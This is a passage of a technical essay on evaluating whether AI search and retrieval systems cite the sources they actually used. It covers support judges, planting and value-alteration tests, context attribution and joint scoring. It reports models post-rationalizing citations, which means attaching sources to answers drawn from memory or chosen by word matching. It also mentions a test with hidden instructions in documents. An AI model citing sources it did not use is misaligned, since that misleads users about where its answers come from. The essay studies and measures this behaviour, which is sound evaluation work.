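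Narayanan Venkit and colleagues distinguish a different pair of failures. They make one table of which statements cite which sources and another of which sources support which statements, as judged by a language model. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are also in the support table. Citation thoroughness is the share of the support table that the answer cites. In their own example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. They also count the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether the answer cites them there or not. In August 2025 the results were:

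| Tool | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Citation accuracy isn't enough on its own, because a tool can keep it high by citing only its safest statements. Most of YouChat's citations were accurate, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

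I would not lean on the exact figures, though.

The figures for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. On average, an answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet fewer than one of its roughly seven relevant statements had any support. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). As in *Cited but Not Verified*, a statement supported only by two sources together counts as unsupported.

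### Google's AI Overviews

The largest of these studies covers a product that people see without choosing it. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries, and 7,583 of them returned an AI Overview. News outlets reported the study in November, but the paper dates from May. Its judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels:

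| Label | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | A cited page confirms that Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a page gives only for the previous year |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | Cited pages date the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and 2024 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
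| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, a seller that no cited page mentions |

The last three add up to the headline figure, 11.0% of claims without support. About 42% of the overviews had no such claim.

The true figure could be lower because the crawler skipped social media and video sites. More than half of the contradicted or unmentioned claims were in overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so 5.3% is best read as a lower limit for this error.

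The 11% figure also doesn't measure whether each link supports the claim beside it. The judge compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, so a claim passed if any of them supported it, even if the link beside it led to a different page. This test is more lenient than that of Onweller and colleagues, who judged each claim only against the page cited for it. The 11% therefore shouldn't be compared with their much higher failure rates.

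Xu and colleagues found that the share of supported claims was largely independent of the credibility of the cited sites, so citing more credible sites would not necessarily mean that more claims are supported.

### Where judges go wrong

All of these results depend on the judge's accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared their entailment model with human annotators and found it was right 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. It missed 18% of the sentences whose citations were insufficient. When it labelled a citation irrelevant, it was wrong about a third of the time, largely because it couldn't recognise partial support.

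Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, combined seven sets of claims that people had labelled as supported or not. Even a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained for the task reached only about 80% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The models are now old, but the kinds of error are still worth checking for. Li and colleagues examined 321 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made when it explained its reasoning:

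- In 66% of them, the model missed a fine detail or drew a wrong inference. One source described a man as a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, and the model accepted this as support for the claim that he became a traitor.
- In about 27%, the people had seen more than the model. They had read the whole web page, while the model got only an extract, so some of its "mistakes" were reasonable verdicts on what it had.

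Giving the model the question as well didn't help. The model sometimes rejected a passage that supported the claim because the passage didn't answer the question. With stricter instructions, the model mostly just wrongly accepted fewer claims and wrongly rejected more.

Two labels are too few for many citations. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, use four, which the claim that Northfield received £600 for the roof can illustrate:

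| Label | Cited item |
|---|---|
| Supportive | M-03, which lists both payments |
| Partially supportive | P-317, which accounts for £480 |
| Contradictory | The treasurer's memo, which puts the total at £500 |
| Irrelevant | P-352, which is for gutter work |

The CAQA benchmark has 161,174 examples. A program took linked facts that prove an answer, then deleted one fact to make the support partial or swapped the answer to make a contradiction. A language model turned the result into prose. Partial support was the hardest label to identify. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.46 on it, or 0.52 with examples in the prompt. Judges often labeled it full support. Shared words also misled them, so a passage about who designed a video game could pass as support for a claim about its soundtrack.

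Most models that Hu and colleagues trained on CAQA scored above 0.9, but one of them, Vicuna-13B, fell from 0.93 to 0.38 on real system outputs that people had labelled. It had probably learned how the program makes CAQA's examples, which is a narrower skill than judging support.

A more recent measurement found much higher accuracy. Two annotators checked 100 of the verdicts in the Google study, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Weighting the results by how common each label is gives an accuracy of 95.6%. This doesn't prove that judges have improved by that much, because the claims were short and the sources differed from those in the older tests.

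Even at 95.6%, the result could have a large error. Both wrong verdicts were among the 40 that passed a claim as supported. If those two claims had no support, and 5% of all passes were wrong in the same way, about 15.5% of claims would be unsupported instead of 11.0%. An evaluator estimating a low failure rate should therefore check many more passes than failures.

A judge's errors also matter more once a system is tuned to score well with it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points but the human score rose by only 4.6, so nearly half of the gain did not appear in the human evaluation. On another set, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9.

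An evaluator can test a judge on cases with known answers before using it. For the ledger, the judge should accept P-317 as support for "£480 for the roof repair on 14 March", reject P-352 for the same claim, and rate P-317 as partial support for the £600 total.

### Masking a citation and restoring it

An evaluator can also test citations without asking anyone whether the cited evidence supports the claim. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (2024) introduces a method called citation masking and recovery. The evaluator picks one evidence passage at random and removes its citation markers from the text. An annotator then reads the passage, the rest of the evidence and the masked text, and marks every sentence that should cite the passage. Precision is the share of marked sentences that originally cited the passage, and recall is the share of sentences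 originally citing it that the annotator marked.

In the three-sentence answer, only the first sentence cites P-317. If that marker is hidden, an annotator would probably mark the first sentence and the second, which is about the £480. Recall would then be 1 and precision 0.5, and the extra mark would show that the second sentence is missing a citation. If the P-352 marker is hidden instead, a careful annotator would mark nothing because no sentence is about gutters, so recall would be 0.

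The annotator doesn't see which citation the system chose, so a plausible-looking one can't sway them. However, they may put a citation back because the topic fits, even if the passage supports only half the sentence. The method also lowers the score of a writer who cites a source once and doesn't repeat the marker. It works best as a second check on a sample of answers that a judge has already scored.

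### Combining support with attribute matching

Where reference evidence exists, an evaluator can run both tests and look at the disagreements:

| Attributes match? | Supports the claim? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The right record, or a double whose differences the claim doesn't mention |
| yes | no | A decoy such as P-352, a citation that supports only part of the claim, or a judge's error |
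| no | yes | A valid alternative such as M-03, or a second-hand source |
| no | no | A wrong citation |

The third row is the main reason to add a support check, as CiteVQA does with its relevance score. But a person should read a sample of these cases. A treasurer's memo that happened to give the right total would be in the same row as M-03, because the judge checks whether the claim follows from the memo, not whether the treasurer was in a position to know the total.

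A high support score doesn't mean the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues tested a system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but it found less than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT.

Support also doesn't show where a claim came from. In another of their tests, ChatGPT answered questions without any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These passages fully supported 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT was given passages before answering. A better search program would narrow that gap, but the attached passages would still have had no influence on the answers.

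## Testing whether the system used what it cited

Matching and support checks both compare a finished answer with the documents it cites, so neither can distinguish a system that adds up P-317 and P-341 from one that guesses £600 and looks up the two records afterwards. Their answers would differ only if the inputs changed. If P-317 had recorded £530, the first system would have answered £650 and the second would still have answered £600. To test whether a system used the records it cited, an evaluator therefore has to change the inputs and run the system again, or examine the model while it runs.

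Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was among the model's inputs, supports the statement and causally affected it. Post-rationalization, in which the model attaches a source to an answer it already has, fails the last condition. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from this definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely instead on other evidence or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

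### Planting words from the claim

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction by planting words from the model's own answer in a different passage:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The evaluator copies a few words from a cited statement and appends them to a passage that the statement did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the evaluator checks whether the statement now cites the doctored passage.

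The original test used Command R+, a 2024 model that its developer had trained to cite sources. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the copied words reappeared in the answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

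They scored every rerun, whether or not the copied words reappeared. Even with nothing planted, those words came back in 60% to 74% of answers, so their return says little about the plant. They also added a control. A raw rate shows how often the model cites the doctored passage, but the model might have cited it anyway. The control is a run on the same passages without the planted words, and the difference is the attributable rate:

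$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{control}).$$

In the main version of the test, the evaluator plants the words in a retrieved passage that the claim did not cite. The control rate must then be zero, because removing the words restores the original input exactly and the same input gives the same answer, since the model always picked its most probable next word.

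| Questions | Citations that moved | Control | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and Khan and Bhuyan put their rate at roughly one citation in seven. That matches two of the three, but the combined rate is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth, which has a lower rate, uses other web pages and has longer answers. Nobody has established which of these differences lowers the rate, so a figure from one dataset shouldn't be treated as a model's general rate.

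Scoring every rerun explains only part of the drop from 57% to 14%. Even if none of the reruns that Wallat and colleagues left out had cited the doctored passage, their rate would have been between 36% and 40%. The rest of the drop could come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words.

The control adds no words to the passage, so the attributable rate also includes any effect of making the passage four words longer. A control that appended four words from an unrelated answer would separate this effect from that of the planted words.

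In another version, the evaluator plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the raw rate is 79% to 90%, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization without the control. The control rate is 100%, because the evaluator picked only passages that the first answer had cited. Subtracting it gives an attributable rate between -10 and -21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

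### Training on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also teaches agents to cite what they used, comparing three agents that other groups had trained this way with the Qwen model they were all built from. How often Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations differed from the original model by between -1.6 and +4.3 points, depending on the dataset, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search moved its citations more often than the original on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

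The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but were given five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. It's unsurprising that the training didn't help, since an agent gets the full reward for a right answer even if its citation is wrong.

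### What a moved citation shows

Suppose a system writes "Northfield received £480 for the roof on 14 March" and cites P-317. The evaluator appends "Northfield £480 roof 14 March" to P-208, a payment for window cleaning, and the system then cites P-208 instead. The system may just be matching words. But P-208 now contains most of the claim, so a system instructed to cite a passage containing the claim has arguably followed its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and did not check by hand how often it applies.

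The objection is weaker if the planted words don't make a claim by themselves. "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role, although the cartoon summary mentions the Joker just before it. An evaluator could ask a judge whether each doctored passage supports the claim, and count only the citations that move to passages that don't support it.

Even then, a moved citation doesn't prove that the first one was false. A system could take the £480 from P-317 and afterwards choose its citation by looking for the passage with the most words in common, so its first citation would name the true source only by luck. The test can also miss false citations. A system that remembers an answer and then carefully looks for the passage that best supports it might never cite the planted passage. The test measures how easily wording can redirect a system's citations. A high rate of moved citations is a good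 reason to distrust the system's citations in general, but it's weak evidence about where any particular answer came from.

### Altering the cited item

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. In the ledger, the evaluator changes the £480 in P-317 to £530 and asks the question again.

| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| £650 | The system took the amount from P-317 |
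| £600 | The system got the amount or the total from somewhere else, or rejected the change |
| Any other answer | Undetermined |

Changing the sources can also show that the system cited one it didn't use. If it read P-352 but cited P-317, changing P-317 has no effect, while changing P-352 raises the total to £650.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of those passages. In another, it followed the passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

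The share of claims that kept the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models that reliably used the citation format, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages. So a citation did not indicate that the model had used the passages.

The rates depend on how believable the false value is:

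| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a model's answer stays the same after a date in the cited passage is changed by 150 years, the model may still have used the original passage and disregarded the edited one because the new date was implausible. For a roof payment, £530 is therefore a better test value than £48,000 because it is more plausible.

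The evaluator must also change the value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages' text but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Correcting this reduced the measured rate of answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a ledger, the old amount could remain in a running balance, a file name or the monthly statement.

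Some models can detect the edit. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date but added that the source might be wrong. About a quarter of its answers included a caveat like this, while the smaller models' answers almost never did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Current models are far more capable and may well detect more edits, which is another reason to keep the false values plausible and consistent.

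### Memorized answers and support scores

An evaluator can check for memorized answers by asking the question without any documents. If the system answers correctly, it could have relied on memory when it had the documents, but it may not have. Abbas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B passages in which they had changed the original values. Without passages, the model could produce the original value for 220 of the claims tested, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. For the 205 values it couldn't produce, it kept the original in 2.9% of cases.

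They also tried to find the memorized claims with four automatic support checkers, and the results were close to chance. The checkers seem to have missed that a claim and its source gave different numbers. None of the 35 memorized claims from Qwen2.5-7B had a cited passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of the other cited claims, so a simple text search would have separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The researchers instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so the claim has support either way. That is true of ordinary passages, where even a perfect judge couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart, but the edit had removed the original value from every passage in this test.

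Another shortcut compares the probability the model assigns to a value with and without the passages. This was the best of the ten methods Abbas and colleagues compared, but even at its most accurate, fewer than half of the claims it flagged had come from memory. It mainly detects which facts the model has memorized, and the model often takes a memorized fact from the passage anyway.

### Removing items and dealing with copies

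Some evidence contains no value that an evaluator can change, but an evaluator can remove any item. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example with two passages: Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum, and Mara Lin was born in Bellhaven. Without the second passage, a system should report that the evidence doesn't give the founder's birthplace. If it still answers Bellhaven, it got the answer from somewhere else.

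The same study includes a control that rewords the evidence without changing its meaning. Its agent responded correctly to 92% of these edits and to 69% of the edits that changed the meaning. Without this control, an evaluator can't tell whether an answer changed because the evidence was gone or because the model is sensitive to any change in its input.

Removing a document takes more work with an agent, because it can change the agent's later searches. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents a search returned and replays the run from that point, keeping the earlier steps identical. It repeats this for every document at every search, so a run with six searches needs 60 replays.

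Copies are the main weakness of removal, and also of masking when it is used to build the reference evidence. If the system has P-317, P-341 and the monthly statement M-03, removing only P-317 or only M-03 leaves the answer at £600, so testing one item at a time would suggest that the system used neither. Copies are also common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, 30 of the 145 annotated questions about single pages depended on a fact that had a copy.

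Removing every copy of a fact at once shows whether the system needed the fact, but not which copy it used. Giving each copy a different value can show which one it used. If P-317 records £530 and M-03 lists the same payment as £550, an answer of £650 points to P-317 and one of £670 points to M-03. However, the documents now contradict each other, so the system may not use the same copy it used when they agreed.

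If the system memorized the answer or can read it in a second copy, the answer stays the same when the cited source is removed, so removal can't distinguish the two cases. Memorization is less of a problem with a private ledger, because its payments are unlikely to be in any training data. But the total may still be in an earlier message or in notes that an agent has saved.

### Estimating influence from many partial removals

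Context attribution scores each input by its influence on a statement. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each input in turn and measures how much the probability of generating the statement falls. This takes one run per input and misses the influence of duplicated inputs, because when one copy is removed, the system can still use the other.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead. Let $v_j$ be 1 if input $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model produces the original statement from the inputs that remain. ContextCite fits a linear model to the log-odds:

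$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of input $j$. Each run keeps each input with probability one half. A method called LASSO then estimates the weights, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few inputs. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. Each run only has to compute the probability of the original answer, not generate a new one, and the same runs can score every statement in the answer.

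Copies don't fit this linear model well. Suppose P-317 and M-03 both give the £480 payment, and the log-odds of the sentence about it are 4 if at least one is present and -4 if both are missing. Without the penalty, the best fit has a weight of 4 for each document and $b = -2$:

| Inputs present | True log-odds | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 6 |
| P-317 only | 4 | 2 |
| M-03 only | 4 | 2 |
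| Neither | -4 | -2 |

P-317 would have a weight of 8 if it were the only copy. With two copies, the documents share the credit, and each gets a weight of 4. This is better than leave-one-out, which would give both of them zero, but the linear model wrongly predicts that removing one copy will lower the log-odds by 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few runs out of the fit and checking the model's predictions against them, which would reveal this error.

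*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that scores based on attention, the model's internal weighting of its input, split credit in a similar way. It also warns against scoring the question as one of the inputs. Removing the question disrupts any answer, so the question can receive most of the credit that would otherwise go to the documents.

Scores can be misleading when a statement follows from earlier ones in the answer. If an answer lists payments of £480 and £120 and then gives the total, the model can calculate £600 from its own earlier sentences. ContextCite keeps those sentences in place when it scores the total, so both payment records may get low scores even though the total depends on them. The evaluator should also score the sentences about the individual payments.

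There is good evidence that ContextCite can find an influential input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents, and when those instructions changed a model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time. It did much worse when Abbas and colleagues used it to separate memorized claims from claims that followed the passages. Given one claim of each kind, it would put them in the right order 50.7% of the time, no better than chance.

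### Attribution when the model already knows the content

A low score is ambiguous because the input may be irrelevant or the model may already have known the information in it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) studied this by training three models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each test question came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. The study applied ContextCite and three other methods to the models before and after this training.

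The rankings changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training documents. Every method's accuracy was about 0.5, the same as random guessing.

They consider a method unfaithful if its rankings change in this way, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. This standard isn't entirely fair to ContextCite, which measures influence rather than support. Its score should fall if a model has learned a fact and relies less on the passage. Because the score depends on both the passage and the model, an evaluator can't apply it to another model or treat a low score as proof that the passage is irrelevant.

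Trinh and colleagues also measure whether the highest-scoring passages are sufficient and whether they are necessary. Let $A$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly with a given set of passages:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

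For the largest model, the three passages that a method called TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00, meaning that they gave the full benefit of all six passages by themselves. Their necessity was only 0.44, because more than half of the benefit remained when they were removed. An evaluator who looked only at necessity would have underrated them.

For agents, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the log one step at a time and measure how the probability of the final action changes. If $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the first $i$ steps and $a$ is the action, the gain from step $i$ is

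$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

They then test the individual sentences within the steps that have the largest gains. In their motivating example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund because its memory contains high ratings for past refunds. The method is promising, but they built only eight cases to test it. It also favours whatever comes first, so whichever of P-317 and M-03 the agent opens first will get most of the credit for the £480.

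### Examining the model's internals

All of these tests involve changing the inputs and inferring use from what happens. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined how one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decides whether to add a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. In the prompt, they told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

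They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measures the effect. The measure here was the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}.$$

Each term is that preference in one run. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

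No single component controls citing. Disrupting one important component removed more than 60% of the preference, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model seems to rely heavily on whether the same name appears in the document and the question. Changing its internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question could produce or prevent the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. Changing its state at the answer, "Kampala", had less effect than van Dort and Heuss had expected to see if citing depended on the model having taken the answer from the document.

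Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering. In support of this, when they amplified by 20% the components involved in citing, the model restored over 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. But on harder questions with several documents, similar interventions also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the two processes may not be fully separate. To settle this, they would need to trace how the model produces its answers, which they did not do. Their study covers one small model and does not show whether any particular answer came from memory.

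### Access, runs and negative results

The tests have very different requirements. Some require control over the system's inputs, which for a web search agent means saving the search results and feeding edited copies back to it. This may be impossible if the system exposes only its final text.

| Test | Access | Runs | What a negative result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Control of the inputs | 2 per claim, or 3 if the control needs its own run | These words did not redirect the citation. The answer may still come from memory. |
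| Altering a value | Control of the inputs | 2 per value | The altered item did not determine the answer in this run. The system may have used another copy or its memory, or distrusted the edit. |
| Removing items | Control of the inputs | 1, plus 1 for each item or group | The system could give the answer without the item. It may still have used it. |
| Context attribution | Control of the inputs and the probabilities of the output | 1, plus 32 to 256 scoring runs for ContextCite | The item had little estimated influence, given the other inputs and what the model knows. |
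| Activation patching | The model's internals | 2 per example, plus 1 for each patch | This part of the model had little effect on citing in these examples. |

These numbers hold only if the same input always gives the same answer. Many systems' answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator should run both the original and the edited version several times. If a system answers £600 in only nine of ten unedited runs, one different answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

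Altering a value is the best first test for most evaluations. It requires no access to the model, and a change in the answer from £600 to £650 is hard to explain unless the system used the altered record. If the answer stays at £600, the evaluator can change the other copies, then remove every copy, and then ask the question with no documents.

The result applies only to claims that the evaluator can test. Abbas and colleagues found a suitable value in about 70% of the short factual answers but in only 16.5% of the longer explanations. The number of tests also limits how certain the result is. If an evaluator alters 100 randomly chosen values and the answer changes to match every time, the true failure rate among such claims could be as high as about 3%.

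## Scoring the answer and the evidence together

Each test described so far gives an output a mark for its evidence. To compare whole systems, an evaluator has to combine this with the mark for the answer, and the two averages are not enough to work out how often both succeed. If a system's answers are right on 80% of the questions and its evidence passes on 65%, both could succeed on as few as 45% of the questions or as many as 65%.

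The evaluator therefore has to count the combinations. A made-up System A might produce these results on 100 questions:

| | Evidence passes | Evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 60 | 20 |
| Answer wrong | 5 | 15 |

The 20 are correct answers without supporting evidence, such as an answer of £600 that cites P-352. In the 5, the system found the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, such as adding £480 and £120 and getting £620. The first fault needs better search or citation, and the second needs better reasoning.

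Grounded accuracy is the share of all questions on which both the answer and the evidence pass. The unsupported share is the share of correct answers whose evidence fails. The two are linked:

$$\text{grounded accuracy} = \text{answer accuracy} \times (1 - \text{unsupported share}).$$

For System A this is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Suppose System B gives fewer correct answers but usually has the right evidence for them:

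| Per 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 72 |
| Correct answers with the right evidence | 60 | 66 |
| Unsupported correct answers | 20 | 6 |
| Unsupported share of correct answers | 25% | 8% |

System A leads by eight points if only the answers count, and System B leads by six if the evidence has to pass as well. (With only 100 questions, a six-point lead could easily be luck.)

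### Problems with the unsupported share

The unsupported share leaves out every question the system got wrong. A system that answers only ten of the 100 questions correctly, all with the right evidence, has an unsupported share of zero and a grounded accuracy of 10%. On DataTrace, the benchmark of broken data pipelines by Kwok and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same unsupported share (16% and 15%), but their grounded accuracy is 16% and 59%.

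The share is also unstable when a system has few correct answers. Kwok and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-30B, which was right in only 5 of 128 attempts both before and after training. The number of unsupported answers among the five correct ones each time fell from three to one, so the unsupported share fell from 60% to 20%.

The unsupported share can even rise while a system improves. If System A answered ten more questions correctly, five of them with the right evidence, its grounded accuracy would rise from 60% to 65% and its unsupported share from 25% to 28%. An evaluator should report the unsupported share alongside grounded accuracy and the number of correct answers.

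### All-or-nothing scores, products and thresholds

So far the evidence has either passed or failed, but evidence recall can take values in between. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the evidence recall for the same question. There are three common ways to combine them:

- An all-or-nothing score gives a point if $y = 1$ and $r = 1$.
- A threshold score gives a point if $y = 1$ and $r$ is at least some value $\tau$.
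- A product gives $y \times r$, so a right answer with half of the evidence earns half a point.

Suppose every question has two reference items, as in the ledger. System A cited one of the two in each of its 20 unsupported correct answers, and System B cited neither in any of its six.

| Points per 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80 | 72 |
| All-or-nothing | 60 | 66 |
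| Threshold of 0.5 | 80 | 66 |
| Product | 70 | 66 |

System B wins only under the all-or-nothing score. That is the fairest result for the ledger, because a system can pass a threshold of 0.5 by answering £600 and citing only P-317, which accounts for £480. With ten reference items, the all-or-nothing score would be harsh, since a system that missed one item would score zero.

The evaluator has to multiply the answer and evidence scores for each question before averaging. Multiplying System A's overall averages, 80% and 65%, gives 52%, which is lower than its grounded accuracy because its evidence passes more often when its answer is right. None of these scores penalizes extra citations unless F1 replaces recall.

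Kwok and colleagues recalculated their scores at nine thresholds, using 20,026 attempts from their experiments. These are five of them:

| Minimum evidence recall | Grounded accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 41.0% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 34.9% | 41.1% |
| 0.6 | 18.0% | 69.7% |
| 0.9 | 12.3% | 79.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly halves grounded accuracy. The drop is large because a reference path contains only a few objects. If the path has four, finding two is enough at 0.5 but not at 0.6. Kwok and colleagues point out that the types of fault with the most unsupported answers stay much the same at every threshold, but this doesn't show that the ranking of the systems is stable too. An evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing any results and also publish the scores at several others.

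### Right answers with the wrong box

The joint score in CiteVQA is called Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA). Ma and colleagues calculate it from three marks. An LLM judge rates the answer from 0 to 5 (Ans) and rates how well the cited regions support it, also from 0 to 5 (Rel). A program then calculates recall (Rec), the share of crucial elements for which the system drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A question scores 1 if

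$$\text{Ans} \ge 4 \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \ge 0.6),$$

and 0 otherwise. If a question has one or two crucial elements, a recall of 0.6 requires all of them. If it has three, two are enough.

| Model | Answer score | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
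| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answer score of the 20 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best SAA by a wide margin. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may score very differently.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answer about equally well, yet their joint scores (SAA) are more than 40 points apart. The answer score is an average rating multiplied by 20, while SAA is a share of questions, so subtracting GPT-5.4's SAA of 59.0 from its answer score of 87.1 doesn't give the percentage of its answers that were right but unsupported. If the judge gives only whole numbers, though, the averages imply that at least 68% of GPT-5.4's answers and 65% of Qwen3.6-Plus's have a rating of 4 or 5. Of the answers with those ratings, between 13% and 41% are unsupported for GPT-5.4, and between 73% and 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The exact shares are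 unknown, but the ranges don't overlap, so Qwen3.6-Plus's right answers are unsupported more often.

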